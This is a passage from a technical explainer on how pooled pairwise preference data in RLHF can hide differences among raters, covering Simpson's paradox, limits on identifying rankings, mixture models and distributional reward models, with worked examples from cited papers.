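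The model fails because the same two weights must account for every comparison. The dispute over A, B and C largely determines those weights, and the tiny difference between C and D has little influence. A model that could score each response separately would avoid this problem. As Halpern and colleagues explain, such a model ranks by Borda count, and when each rater has a consistent ranking, a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count.

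Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that more flexible models can also fail to respect unanimous preferences. This can happen when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. They also proved that, under some further assumptions, linear models do respect unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point in all directions equally often. Real datasets are unlikely to look like this, but developers might get closer by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

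Another option is to change the training method. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule for linear models that always respects unanimity, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity less often than linear Bradley–Terry training.

We can't tell from these proofs how often commercial reward models contradict a preference that every rater shares. Commercial models are much larger, and their developers often train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues don't expect perfect unanimity to be common. They study it because it is the strongest agreement raters can express, and every standard voting method respects it.

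### Whether to pool or split

An analyst who has group labels still has to decide whether the pooled or the split figures answer the question. The computer scientist Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, argues that the numbers can't settle this, because the right choice depends on what caused them. Simpson's original example from 1951 shows why:

| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
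|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The treatment seems to help both men and women, but to have no effect when their results are pooled. Here the separate figures for men and women are right. Women were less likely to recover with or without treatment, and they made up a larger share of the treated patients than of the untreated ones, which hid the benefit in the pooled figures. Because the treatment didn't affect patients' sex, a doctor should rely on the separate figures and use the treatment.

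The same numbers could describe patients grouped by blood pressure after treatment instead of by sex, with low blood pressure replacing "men" and high blood pressure replacing "women". Only 13 of the 40 treated patients would then have low blood pressure, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated ones. If the treatment caused that difference, it harmed patients by raising their blood pressure, and the harm canceled out its benefits. In that case, the pooled figures correctly show no overall effect, and comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out the harm.

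Pearl's back-door criterion covers both cases. Splitting by a variable gives the right answer if the treatment doesn't affect that variable and the split removes every source of association between treatment and outcome except the treatment's own effect. If another common cause remains, both the pooled and the split figures can be wrong.

For chatbot raters, country resembles sex in the medical example. A response style can't change where a rater lives, but a rater's country can affect both which styles they see and how they judge them. Developers who want to know which style people prefer should therefore compare the styles within each country, then average the results using the same country weights for both styles. Conversation length is more like blood pressure. If a style encourages users to keep talking, and longer conversations make them happier or more frustrated, comparing only conversations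 of equal length would hide part of the style's effect.

The Berkeley figures are harder to classify because sex may influence which department a person applies to. It is reasonable to use each department's figures to help judge whether departments treated men and women differently, and to use the pooled figures to see that women who applied were less likely to get in overall.

Splitting the data into groups once may not be enough. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. A result that holds in every country could also reverse after a further split by profession. If the choices are anonymous, an analyst can't even split them by country.

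### The search for real cases

No published case seems to show pooling reversing every group's preference in a chatbot preference dataset or on a chatbot leaderboard. This is weak evidence that such reversals don't happen, because few datasets could reveal them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) set out to compare different pools of raters and found two well-known datasets unsuitable. In PRISM, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people judge the same item. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without identifying the raters.

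*Whose Gold?* instead used MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. This design makes it easy to see where crowdworkers and experts disagree, but it rules out a reversal between them because each group supplies half of the judgments on every comparison. To find a reversal, researchers would need a dataset with group labels in which the groups judged different mixes of responses, with enough judgments from each group on each kind of response to compare them.

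The closest documented case comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where the asker can accept one answer as the best. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) examined whether people's answers get better or worse over a single session. Later answers were more likely to be accepted in the pooled data, but less likely within each group of sessions of the same length. Only people who wrote many answers in one session could supply a seventh or eighth answer, and their answers tended to be more successful throughout.

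## Different populations that produce identical comparison totals

When choices are anonymous, very different populations of raters can produce exactly the same pooled shares. This is true even if every rater judges every pair, so that no group is over-represented in any comparison, each rater always chooses according to a fixed ranking of the responses, and there are enough raters to determine every pooled share exactly. Real raters are less consistent, which makes disagreement hard to distinguish from noise.

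### More unknowns than observations

To describe a population of raters, we need the share who hold each possible ranking of the responses. With M responses, there are M! = M × (M − 1) × … × 1 rankings. The shares add up to 100%, so the last one follows from the others, leaving M! − 1 unknowns. Anonymous comparisons give only one pooled share for each pair of responses, or M(M − 1)/2 in total.

| Responses | Unknown ranking shares | Pooled shares |
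|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 |
| 5 | 119 | 10 |
| 9 | 362,879 | 36 |

When raters compare only two responses, the pooled total shows how many prefer each one. If 70% of the choices favor A, then 70% of raters prefer A. With three or more responses, there are more possible rankings than pairs to compare, so the totals for each pair can't determine how many raters hold each ranking. The gap grows quickly, from six rankings and three pairs for three responses to 362,880 rankings and 36 pairs for nine, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once.

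Some questions can be answered even with too few equations, because no ranking can have a negative share. This restriction sometimes rules out almost all possible populations and sometimes very few, and three responses are enough to show both cases. Below, "ABC" means a ranking with A first and C last.

### An even split, a clear favorite and a cycle

Suppose half the raters hold the ranking ABC and the other half hold CBA. Every pair then splits evenly. The same thing happens if half hold BAC and half hold CAB:

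| | Half ABC, half CBA | Half BAC, half CAB |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled share on every pair | 50% | 50% |
| Raters who rank A first | 50% | 0% |
| Raters who rank B first | 0% | 50% |
| Raters who rank C first | 50% | 50% |
| Raters who rank B last | 0% | 50% |

A chatbot that always gives response B would give everyone in one population their second choice, while in the other it would give half the raters their favorite and half their least favorite. Many other populations also split evenly on every pair. With three responses, this happens if and only if each ranking is as common as its reverse, so each response could be the favorite of anywhere from none to half of the raters.

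The pooled shares are much more informative when one response is clearly ahead. Suppose A beats B with 90% of the choices, A beats C with 80%, and B beats C with 60%. Then 10% of raters prefer B to A, and 20% prefer C to A. If these are entirely different people, 30% of raters prefer something to A and the other 70% rank it first. If everyone who prefers B to A also prefers C to A, only 20% prefer something to A and 80% rank it first. Both extremes are compatible with B's 60% against C:

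| Ranking | Population where 70% rank A first | Population where 80% rank A first |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 50% | 50% |
| ACB | 20% | 30% |
| BAC | 10% | 0% |
| BCA | 0% | 10% |
| CAB | 20% | 10% |

A's first-choice share is therefore partially identified, but within a narrow range.

Suppose that two-thirds of the choices favor A over B, two-thirds favor B over C, and two-thirds favor C over A. These pooled preferences form a cycle, but raters with consistent rankings can produce them, and only one population of such raters does. No ranking matches all three majorities, so each rater agrees with at most two. The three shares add up to 200%, so raters agree with two majorities on average, and every rater must therefore agree with exactly two. Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do that. Of these, only BCA puts B above A, and one-third of the choices favor B over A, so one-third of raters hold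 BCA. The same argument gives one-third each for ABC and CAB.

A cycle in pooled data therefore need not mean that any rater is inconsistent, which social choice theorists call Condorcet's paradox. But if all three majorities were 70%, their shares would add up to 210%, and no population of consistent raters could produce them. With 60% majorities, consistent raters are possible again, but the totals no longer determine a single population, and each response could be the favorite of 20% to 40% of raters.

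A standard reward model would assign A, B and C equal scores for both the two-thirds cycle and the even split, because every response has a Borda count of 50% in both. Someone who kept only the scores couldn't tell the two datasets apart, even though the cycle determines every rater's ranking and the even split determines very little. The Bradley–Terry model fits the even split perfectly but fits the cycle, the more informative dataset, badly.

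### An upper limit on first choices

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, derive a limit that works for any number of responses:

share of raters who rank a response first ≤ that response's lowest pooled share against any alternative

Raters who rank A first choose A in every comparison that includes it. If they make up 30% of the population, A gets at least 30% of the choices against each alternative, and more if other raters also prefer A to that alternative. A's first-choice share therefore cannot be larger than the share of choices it gets against its toughest opponent.

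In the example with a clear favorite, the caps are 80% for A, 10% for B and 20% for C. Since at most 30% of raters rank B or C first, at least 70% rank A first, which gives the same range of 70% to 80% as before. In the two-thirds cycle, each cap is one-third, so the shares add up to 100% only if every response reaches its cap.

Kim and colleagues prove that the caps would be exact if raters could have any preferences, even circular ones, among the responses below their favorite. With three responses, only two are below the favorite, and preferences between two responses can't be circular, so the caps lose no information about first choices. With four or more responses, requiring everyone to have a consistent ranking may rule out some possibilities that the caps allow.

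### Giving responses in proportion to first choices

Kim and colleagues use the caps to pursue what they call population-proportional alignment, in which a chatbot gives each response roughly as often as raters rank it first. The most direct way would be to pick a rater at random each time and give that person's favorite. They prove that no method can reproduce the results of this procedure from pooled comparisons. Suppose two-thirds of raters rank three responses in the order ABC and one-third rank them CBA. A then wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B and with C, and B wins two-thirds of its comparisons with C. A population split equally among ABC, BAC and CAB produces the same shares. A third of raters in the second population rank B first, while none in the first do, but a method that uses only pooled shares has to treat the two populations identically.

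Their alternative is to make each response's frequency proportional to its cap:

frequency of a response = its cap / sum of all the caps

In the clear-favorite example, the caps add up to 110%, so the chatbot gives A about 73% of the time, C 18% and B 9%. With standard RLHF, it would give A every time if nothing kept it close to the original model.

A response's true first-choice share never exceeds its cap, so the chatbot gives each response at least 1/(sum of the caps) times as often as exact proportionality would require. Here the caps sum to 1.1, so the minimum is 1/1.1, or about 91%. A developer can calculate this minimum from the pooled shares without knowing the true first choices.

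The guarantee weakens as the caps grow. If raters split evenly on every pair of M responses, every cap is 50%, the caps add up to M/2, and the guarantee falls to 2/M. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more than 2/M for every population. When the data don't distinguish the responses, the safest policy is to give them all equally often, but half the raters might like one of them best while the rest like it least. With 20 responses, that response would appear 5% of the time instead of 50%.

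Kim and colleagues tested the proportional policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens collection of film ratings. The full rankings showed how many people ranked each film first. In each of 50 runs, they gave the competing methods 100,000 comparisons drawn from these rankings. Films recommended by standard RLHF beat a randomly chosen film in 77.8% of comparisons, and films recommended by Nash learning from human feedback did so in 77.1%. But both methods never recommended at least one film that somebody had ranked first. The proportional policy's win rate was only 59.9%, but its worst-served film appeared, on average, 49% as often as exact proportionality would require.

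The average cap was 0.189, almost four times the average true share, which has to be 0.05 because 20 films divide up 100% of first choices. Kim and colleagues call the estimate "meaningfully tight", which is fair for an upper limit. Two responses' caps can't add up to more than 100%, so the average cap can't exceed 0.5, and 0.189 is much closer to the minimum of 0.05.

The caps also add up to about 3.8, so the guarantee they provide is only about 26%, and the policy did considerably better in the test than a developer could have promised in advance. The caps imply no minimum for any film, because the other 19 caps always add up to well over 100%. They can show that few people rank a film first, but in this test they couldn't confirm that anyone ranks a given film first.

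Kim and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on choices by two simulated groups that made up 80% and 20% of the raters. When one group wanted friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones, the less well-served group got its preferred style about 50% as often as its share of the raters would require. The figure was 38% with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the groups wanted answers suited to a schoolchild and to a PhD student, the figures were 14% and 13%, respectively. Another language model classified the answers, and Kim and colleagues say its errors obscured the results.

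It's also debatable whether first choices are the right target. The policy doesn't depend on how raters order the responses below their favorite. If half the raters rank three responses ABC and half rank them CBA, B may be a good compromise, but the policy isn't designed to find compromises. Kim and colleagues prove that a method can't both guarantee some proportionality and always give a response that beats every other by majority. They offer developers a parameter for choosing between the two goals. In the film test, turning it up raised the win rate to 77.8% and reduced proportionality to zero.

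### Fishburn's example

Economists encountered the same problem well before anyone trained chatbots on comparisons. In 1959, Block and Marschak introduced the random utility model, which explains a population's choices by the share of people who hold each ranking of the options. Economists usually use the model with data on how often people choose each option from every possible set of options, which is richer than the pairwise data in preference datasets.

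*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) explains that these richer data always determine the ranking shares when there are three options or fewer. Raters who choose B over C but don't choose B from all three responses must prefer A to B, so their ranking is ABC. The share of raters with the ranking ABC is therefore B's share against C minus B's share among all three. In the even split, this is 50% − 0% = 50% for the population of ABC and CBA raters, and 50% − 50% = 0% for the population of BAC and CAB raters. A developer could tell the two populations apart by asking raters for the best of three responses, even if the answers were anonymous.

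With four options, the richer data may not be enough. Fishburn showed this in 1998 with two populations:

- Half ABCD and half BADC
- Half ABDC and half BACD

In both populations, everyone prefers A and B to C and D, half prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D. The people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, but prefer D to C in the second, so the two populations have no ranking in common. Their choice shares are still the same for every set. When a set contains both A and B, half choose each. When it contains only one of them, everyone chooses that one. When the choice is between C and D, half choose each.

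Suppose A and B are good answers, C and D are poor ones, and A and C are formal while B and D are casual. Raters compare A with B and C with D. In the first population, half the raters prefer the formal answer in both pairs and half prefer the casual one, so they have a lasting disagreement about formality. In the second, half prefer A and D while the other half prefer B and C, so no rater consistently favors either style. Both populations split evenly on each pair, so anonymous choices can't distinguish them, no matter how many are collected.

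Turansick proves that the ranking shares are not unique if and only if the population includes two rankings that have the same set of options at the top, but order that set differently and also order the remaining options differently. It doesn't matter how common the two rankings are. If all possible rankings of four or more options are present, even in tiny numbers, the shares are never unique.

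The Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to choices among more than two options. Turansick shows that whenever choice data on four or more options fit the Luce model, more than one population could have produced them. Turansick also proves that if the data don't determine what share of raters holds each ranking, they don't determine which rankings occur in the population either. So a perfect fit doesn't reveal which rankings raters hold, even when the data include choices from larger sets.

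### Assumptions that make the answer unique

One remedy is to assume that nobody holds certain rankings. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, calculate how many an analyst would have to exclude. If the data include choices from every possible set of n options, the largest list of rankings whose shares are always identifiable has

(n − 2) × 2^(n − 1) + 2

entries. For five options, that is 50 of the 120 rankings. For nine, it is 1,794 of 362,880, so the analyst must rule out more than 99.5% of them. With pairs alone, the same reasoning gives a maximum of one more than the number of pairs, or 37 rankings of nine responses.

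Sometimes the subject matter suggests which rankings to exclude. Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024), in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study what we can learn about a population if each person answers only one comparison. They place every option at a known point in a space and assume that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. They prove that if the space is a line, the pooled shares determine how many people's ideal points fall in each interval between the midpoints of the compared pairs.

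For example, suppose that raters compare summaries of 100, 200 and 400 words and prefer the length closest to their ideal. They choose 100 words over 200 if their ideal is below 150, 100 over 400 if it is below 250, and 200 over 400 if it is below 300. If the pooled shares choosing the shorter summary in these three comparisons are 30%, 55% and 70%, then 30% of raters have an ideal below 150 words, 25% between 150 and 250, 15% between 250 and 300, and 30% above 300. The 200-word summary is the first choice of the 40% whose ideal is between 150 and 300 words.

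This works because it excludes anyone who likes medium summaries least, which leaves only four possible rankings. But the answer depends on the assumed order. For the even split, if B lies between A and C on the line, the only solution is half ABC and half CBA, but if A lies in the middle, it is half BAC and half CAB. Turansick finds the same dependence in Fishburn's example, where two assumed orders each lead to a unique answer, and the answers contradict each other. The pooled choices fit both equally well, so evidence for the order has to come from elsewhere. Such evidence may be easy to find for summary length, but it is much harder to find for answers about abortion or religion.

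Placing raters on a line is also a severe restriction, because they may care about length, tone and accuracy all at once. Tatli and colleagues prove that with two or more dimensions, the pooled shares in general no longer determine how many people are in each region. Assuming there are only a few types of rater doesn't necessarily help. In one of their examples, three comparisons divide a plane into seven regions. Two populations, each concentrated in two regions with none in common, produce the same shares.

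The pooled totals still limit each region's share of people to a range. That share can't exceed the smallest pooled share among the choices the region's members would make, which extends the cap on first choices to a whole pattern of answers. Tatli and colleagues also show how to get a single estimate by assuming that neighboring regions contain similar numbers of people. Their error guarantee has one part that shrinks as more people answer and another that doesn't, because it depends on how well the assumption matches the real population.

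Pooled choices can fit more than one distribution of preferences even when each person's preferences follow a simple formula. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) studies choices between lotteries with money prizes. If everyone maximizes expected utility, pooled choices reveal the whole distribution of preferences. Under a slightly more general theory that adds one weight per prize, pooled choices still reveal the distribution when there are three prizes, but not when there are four.

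### Linking two choices by the same person

Instead of making stronger assumptions, researchers can record which choices came from the same person. Pooled data can show that half the raters prefer A to B and half prefer B to C, but not how many hold both preferences. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, identifies these missing joint shares as the reason the totals don't identify a unique distribution of preferences. For one class of preferences over lotteries with three prizes, Lin shows that linking each person's choices across three pairs is enough to recover a distribution that separate totals do not determine.

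For fixed rankings, the calculation is simple. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must hold ABC, so

share of raters who hold ABC = share who choose both A over B and B over C

Two linked comparisons per rater are therefore enough for three responses, if different random samples of raters answer different combinations of pairs. In the even split, everyone who chooses A over B also chooses B over C if the population consists of ABC and CBA raters, but chooses C over B if it consists of BAC and CAB raters. In Fishburn's example, asking the same people about A and B and then about C and D is enough. Confirming a complete ranking of M responses takes M − 1 linked comparisons, one for each pair of neighbors in the ranking.

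A rater ID is enough to link comparisons made by the same rater. But linked comparisons require more work from each rater, and Tatli and colleagues studied single answers because longer questionnaires cost more, tire people out and raise privacy concerns.

Each InstructGPT ranking shows how one contractor compared several responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't show how common that ranking is among raters. To find out whether people who prefer formal answers to one prompt also prefer them for another, a developer has to keep the rater IDs for both prompts.

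## Inferring hidden rater types from anonymous comparisons

An analyst can't tell from pooled shares which rankings raters hold, partly because raters could hold any mix of them. The analyst can narrow the possibilities by assuming that raters belong to a few hidden types and that each type follows the Bradley–Terry model. If there are two types, an analyst with unlimited anonymous choices can usually work out what each type prefers and how common it is. The most important exceptions are populations split into camps with opposite views, because developers would especially want to detect those splits.

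With two types, the model is

pooled share for A over B = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

where w is the fraction of choices that come from type 1, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each type prefers A to B. This is the earlier formula for a batch, except that w is now unknown too. The extra assumption is that p₁ and p₂ follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with one set of scores for each type.

### Fitting two types by expectation–maximization

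The usual way to fit such a model is expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing which type made each choice and updating the description of the types:

1. Start with a guess for w and for each type's scores. The two sets of scores must differ, or the types will never separate.
2. In the expectation step, calculate the probability that each recorded choice came from type 1, given the current guess.
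3. In the maximization step, set w to the average of those probabilities. Then refit each type's scores to all the choices, weighting each choice by the probability that it came from that type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose raters choose A over B in 70 of 100 comparisons. The analyst first guesses that there are two equally common rater types, and that type 1 chooses A 80% of the time and type 2 chooses it 40% of the time. Type 1 is then twice as likely as type 2 to choose A, so each choice of A has a 67% probability of coming from type 1. Each choice of B has a 25% probability. Averaging these probabilities over the 100 choices raises the estimated share of type 1 from 50% to 54%. Using them as weights to re-estimate how often each type chooses A raises the rates to 86% for type 1 and 51% for type 2. The new estimates reproduce the pooled share of 70%,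 and further rounds don't change them.

But if the analyst starts from 90% and 30%, EM stops at 93% and 40%, with w at 56%, and these estimates also reproduce the 70% exactly. EM returns an answer even when the data don't determine one, as here, where there are three unknowns and only one pooled share. Data on more responses narrow the possibilities, because each type's scores must fit all the pairs at once.

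The expectation step works much better when the analyst knows which choices came from the same rater, because the evidence from those choices multiplies. Ten choices that are each twice as likely under type 1 give odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of type 1. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses linked choices in this way to train a separate chatbot for each type.

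In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) also link each rater's choices together, but they assign the rater entirely to the type that best explains them. They tested this on 60 GPT-4-simulated users from two groups with different tastes, and after four rounds every user was in the right group. They also found that when one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's only 42%.

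If each anonymous comparison counts as a separate rater, this all-or-nothing assignment would produce two completely opposed types whatever the raters thought. Every choice of A over B would go to the type whose current scores favor A over B more strongly, and every choice of B over A would go to the other type. The same would happen on every pair, so one type's choices would all fit a single ranking and the other's would all fit the reverse ranking. The starting guess would determine what the two types disagreed about.

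### Why five responses can be enough

With n responses, each of the two types has n − 1 unknown scores, because only differences between scores matter and one score can be set arbitrarily. Including w, there are 2n − 1 unknowns in total and n(n − 1)/2 pooled shares.

| Responses | Unknowns | Pooled shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 |

At five responses, the shares outnumber the unknowns for the first time, but the equations aren't linear, so they could still have several solutions. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) settled this long-open question by proving that with five or more responses, the pooled shares determine w and both sets of scores, except for a set of populations of measure zero. Such a set can contain infinitely many populations, but one picked at random has no chance of being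 in it, just as a randomly thrown dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line drawn on the dartboard. The labels "type 1" and "type 2" remain interchangeable.

The proof turns the shares into polynomial equations. A result from algebraic geometry implies that almost all populations have a unique solution if one suitable example does. Zhang and colleagues chose an example with five responses, in which 30% of raters belonged to one type, and used algebra software to confirm that it had only one solution. They then extended the result to larger sets of responses. A sixth response adds two unknown scores and five shares, and the equations for the new scores are linear once the other scores are known.

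The theorem covers only two types and assumes the analyst knows every pooled share exactly. It doesn't establish how many comparisons are needed in practice or how long the calculation would take. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), calls mixtures of this kind "notoriously difficult to analyze."

Another problem with preference datasets is that each prompt has its own responses. If an analyst finds a 30% minority type on a prompt about religion and another on a prompt about abortion, the two groups may not be the same people. Without rater IDs, the analyst has to assume something that links them, for example that each type gives features such as length and formality the same weights on every prompt.

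### When two types have opposite views

If one type of rater chooses A over B with probability p, a type with exactly opposite scores chooses A with probability 1 − p. When the two types are equally common, the pooled share choosing A is the average of p and 1 − p, which is always 50%. Every pair splits evenly whether each type picks its favorite 55% or 99% of the time, and also when nobody has a preference. Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove that anonymous choices between two responses can't always reveal how preferences vary.

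Unequal camps don't solve the problem. Simple algebra gives

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p) = (2w − 1) × p + (2 − 2w) × ½

Suppose 70% of raters give responses A to E scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the other 30% hold the opposite scores. In a second population, 40% of raters hold the first set of scores and 60% have no preference. Each response wins the same share of comparisons against each other response in both populations. For example, A beats E 69.3% of the time. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, a developer can't tell whether 30% of raters strongly object to A or 60% are indifferent.

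These cases are consistent with the theorem because almost no randomly chosen population would contain exactly opposite camps. Real camps won't be exact opposites either, but a population close to an exception can be almost as hard to identify. Suppose the 30% minority's views are the reverse of the majority's but 10% milder. The shares then no longer exactly match those of the population in which 60% are indifferent. But if the other 40% of that population hold scores 8% stronger than before, the two populations' shares differ by less than 0.08 percentage points on every pair. Even on the pair where they differ most, it would take about 1.5 million comparisons for the difference to reach two standard errors.

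### A claim that recovery is impossible

*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. It argues that when groups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons can't reveal both the mix of groups and what each group prefers, "regardless of sample size."

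The paper supports this with a simulation of two groups that follow the Bradley–Terry model and have opposing preferences over five attributes. A single reward model trained on their pooled choices gave almost no weight to any attribute. Its average squared error was 0.008 for the pooled population but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. If these are errors in predicted choice rates, the typical error was about 9 percentage points for the pooled population and about 25 within each group. In further runs, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups became more different.

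The simulation shows that a reward model can fit pooled preferences well while being wrong about every individual rater's preferences. It doesn't test whether the groups can be recovered, because the fitted model had only one set of scores. A model with two sets might have found them, though opposing groups are the hardest case for such a model.

The position paper's claim is right about pooled data in general, because different mixes of rankings can produce the same totals. But it is too broad, because the theorem shows that two Bradley–Terry types can usually be recovered when they judge at least five responses. The logistic formula limits which combinations of shares each type can have across pairs, so the way the pooled shares depart from a single Bradley–Terry model contains information about the types.

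An analyst can rely on this information only if the formula is accurate. If all raters hold the same views but their choices don't quite follow the logistic curve, a single set of scores will fit imperfectly, and a two-type model may account for the misfit with a second type that doesn't exist. The position paper recommends that researchers report how much their conclusions change when they assume a different mix of groups, which would help expose such cases.

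### What three-way choices add

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each rater to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two. The next table shows why this helps. Each population in it has two camps of equal size, and each camp's choices among three responses follow the Luce model. In each population as a whole, raters split evenly on every pair of responses.

| Population | Raters who choose B over A | Raters who choose B from A, B and C |
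|---|---|---|
| No one has a preference | 50% | 33.3% |
| Camps with scores 1, 0, −1 and −1, 0, 1 | 50% | 24.5% |
| Camps with scores 2, 0, −2 and −2, 0, 2 | 50% | 11.7% |

Both camps rank B in the middle, so the stronger their views are, the less often raters pick it from the full set. Comparing A with B can't show how strong those views are, because one camp's choices of B cancel out the other camp's choices of A.

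The underlying theorem comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and coauthors. The theorem applies when a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and each rater has their own weights. If the responses vary enough in these features, one three-way choice from each of an unlimited number of raters determines the whole distribution of weights. The analyst doesn't have to assume there are only two types, and raters don't have to rank the two responses they reject.

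The formula is still essential, because without it three-way choices can fail too, as in Fishburn's example. The features must also be the ones raters care about. If raters care about warmth but the analyst has measured only length and relevance, the estimated weights will not describe their real preferences.

Some developers already collect suitable data. Each InstructGPT ranking shows which response the contractor would pick from any three of the ranked responses, but splitting the ranking into pairs discards this information unless the dataset records which pairs came from the same ranking.

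Even complete rankings may not be enough to identify many rater types. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) study types that follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. They prove that rankings of four alternatives are enough to recover two types, but that k types cannot always be recovered from rankings of fewer than 2k alternatives. Earlier researchers had used such a model to divide Irish voters into four blocs, based on rankings of five candidates. A guarantee for four blocs would require at least eight candidates, so Zhao and colleagues warn that different blocs might fit the votes equally well.

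### Fitting a spread of scores to each response

Distributional preference learning avoids sorting raters into types. One version gives each response a mean score, μ, and a spread, s, and assumes that scores follow a bell curve:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape much like the logistic function. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and estimates the probability of each. Both versions are supposed to give a wide spread to responses that raters disagree about.

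Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the result with r², the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. The rest comes from hidden context, their term for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model. They tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other.

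| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², evenly spaced version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest when the model trained on the combined data without knowing which instruction the raters had followed, so the method did detect that information was missing. But a developer with only the combined data would find its r² hard to interpret, because a value of 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other. r² also does not distinguish lasting disagreement from random choices, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden context. The test also used two sets of instructions, which may divide raters more sharply than personal values do.

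Developers can still use the estimated spreads to avoid divisive answers without knowing who objects to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. When the researchers judged responses by the bottom 1% of the estimated score distribution instead of a single score, that share fell to 13% with the evenly spaced version and 20% with the bell-curve version. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell by only about two percentage points.

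It is harder to learn how divided raters are about a particular response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise choices can't determine the means and spreads in the bell-curve version. The predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every mean, or if you double every mean and every spread, so an estimated spread of 2 has no meaning by itself. The r² figures don't have this problem, because shifting or rescaling all the scores leaves the ratio unchanged.

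Even the order of the spreads, from narrowest to widest, can be ambiguous. In the earlier example about summary length, raters agreed only about medium summaries, yet the bell-curve version can fit the pooled shares equally well whether medium summaries have the narrowest spread or the widest.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two anchors, which are fixed thresholds on the score scale. The analyst needs to know how often each response's score exceeds each threshold, much as if raters had labeled the response bad, normal or good. These two percentages determine the mean and spread of the response's score. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time, its mean and spread are both 1. If it exceeds the lower threshold only 69% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

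The method improved predictions on four preference datasets. Those datasets had no suitable labels from raters, so Fang and colleagues generated labels with other reward models or with language models acting as judges. Their proof requires labels that reflect the same distribution of scores as the raters' choices. A single judge's labels may improve a reward model's predictions, but they aren't good evidence of how widely human raters disagree.

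### Ensembles that match the pooled shares

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for any set of reward models that reproduces the disagreement among raters. They don't try to recover the real population of raters, which they regard as impossible without rater identities. Each model in the set, or ensemble, always favors the response it scores higher. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the weighted share of models that favor a response equals the share of raters who do. For example, if 70% of raters prefer A to B, models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher.

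Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single prompt with known pooled shares. An approximately calibrated one can be small, since an average squared error of ε takes a number of models roughly proportional to 1/ε. Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the pooled shares, then repeatedly add a model trained on the remaining errors and adjust the models' weights.

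They tested this on four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 judgments per comparison. In one dataset, the judgments came from reward models instead of people. Ensembles of two to four models often matched the observed shares better than any single model could if it always sided with one response. That baseline is easy to beat. On a pair that splits 63% to 37%, a model that always picks the majority's favorite is off by 37 points, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 63% exactly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ensembles predict pooled shares better than standard reward models do.

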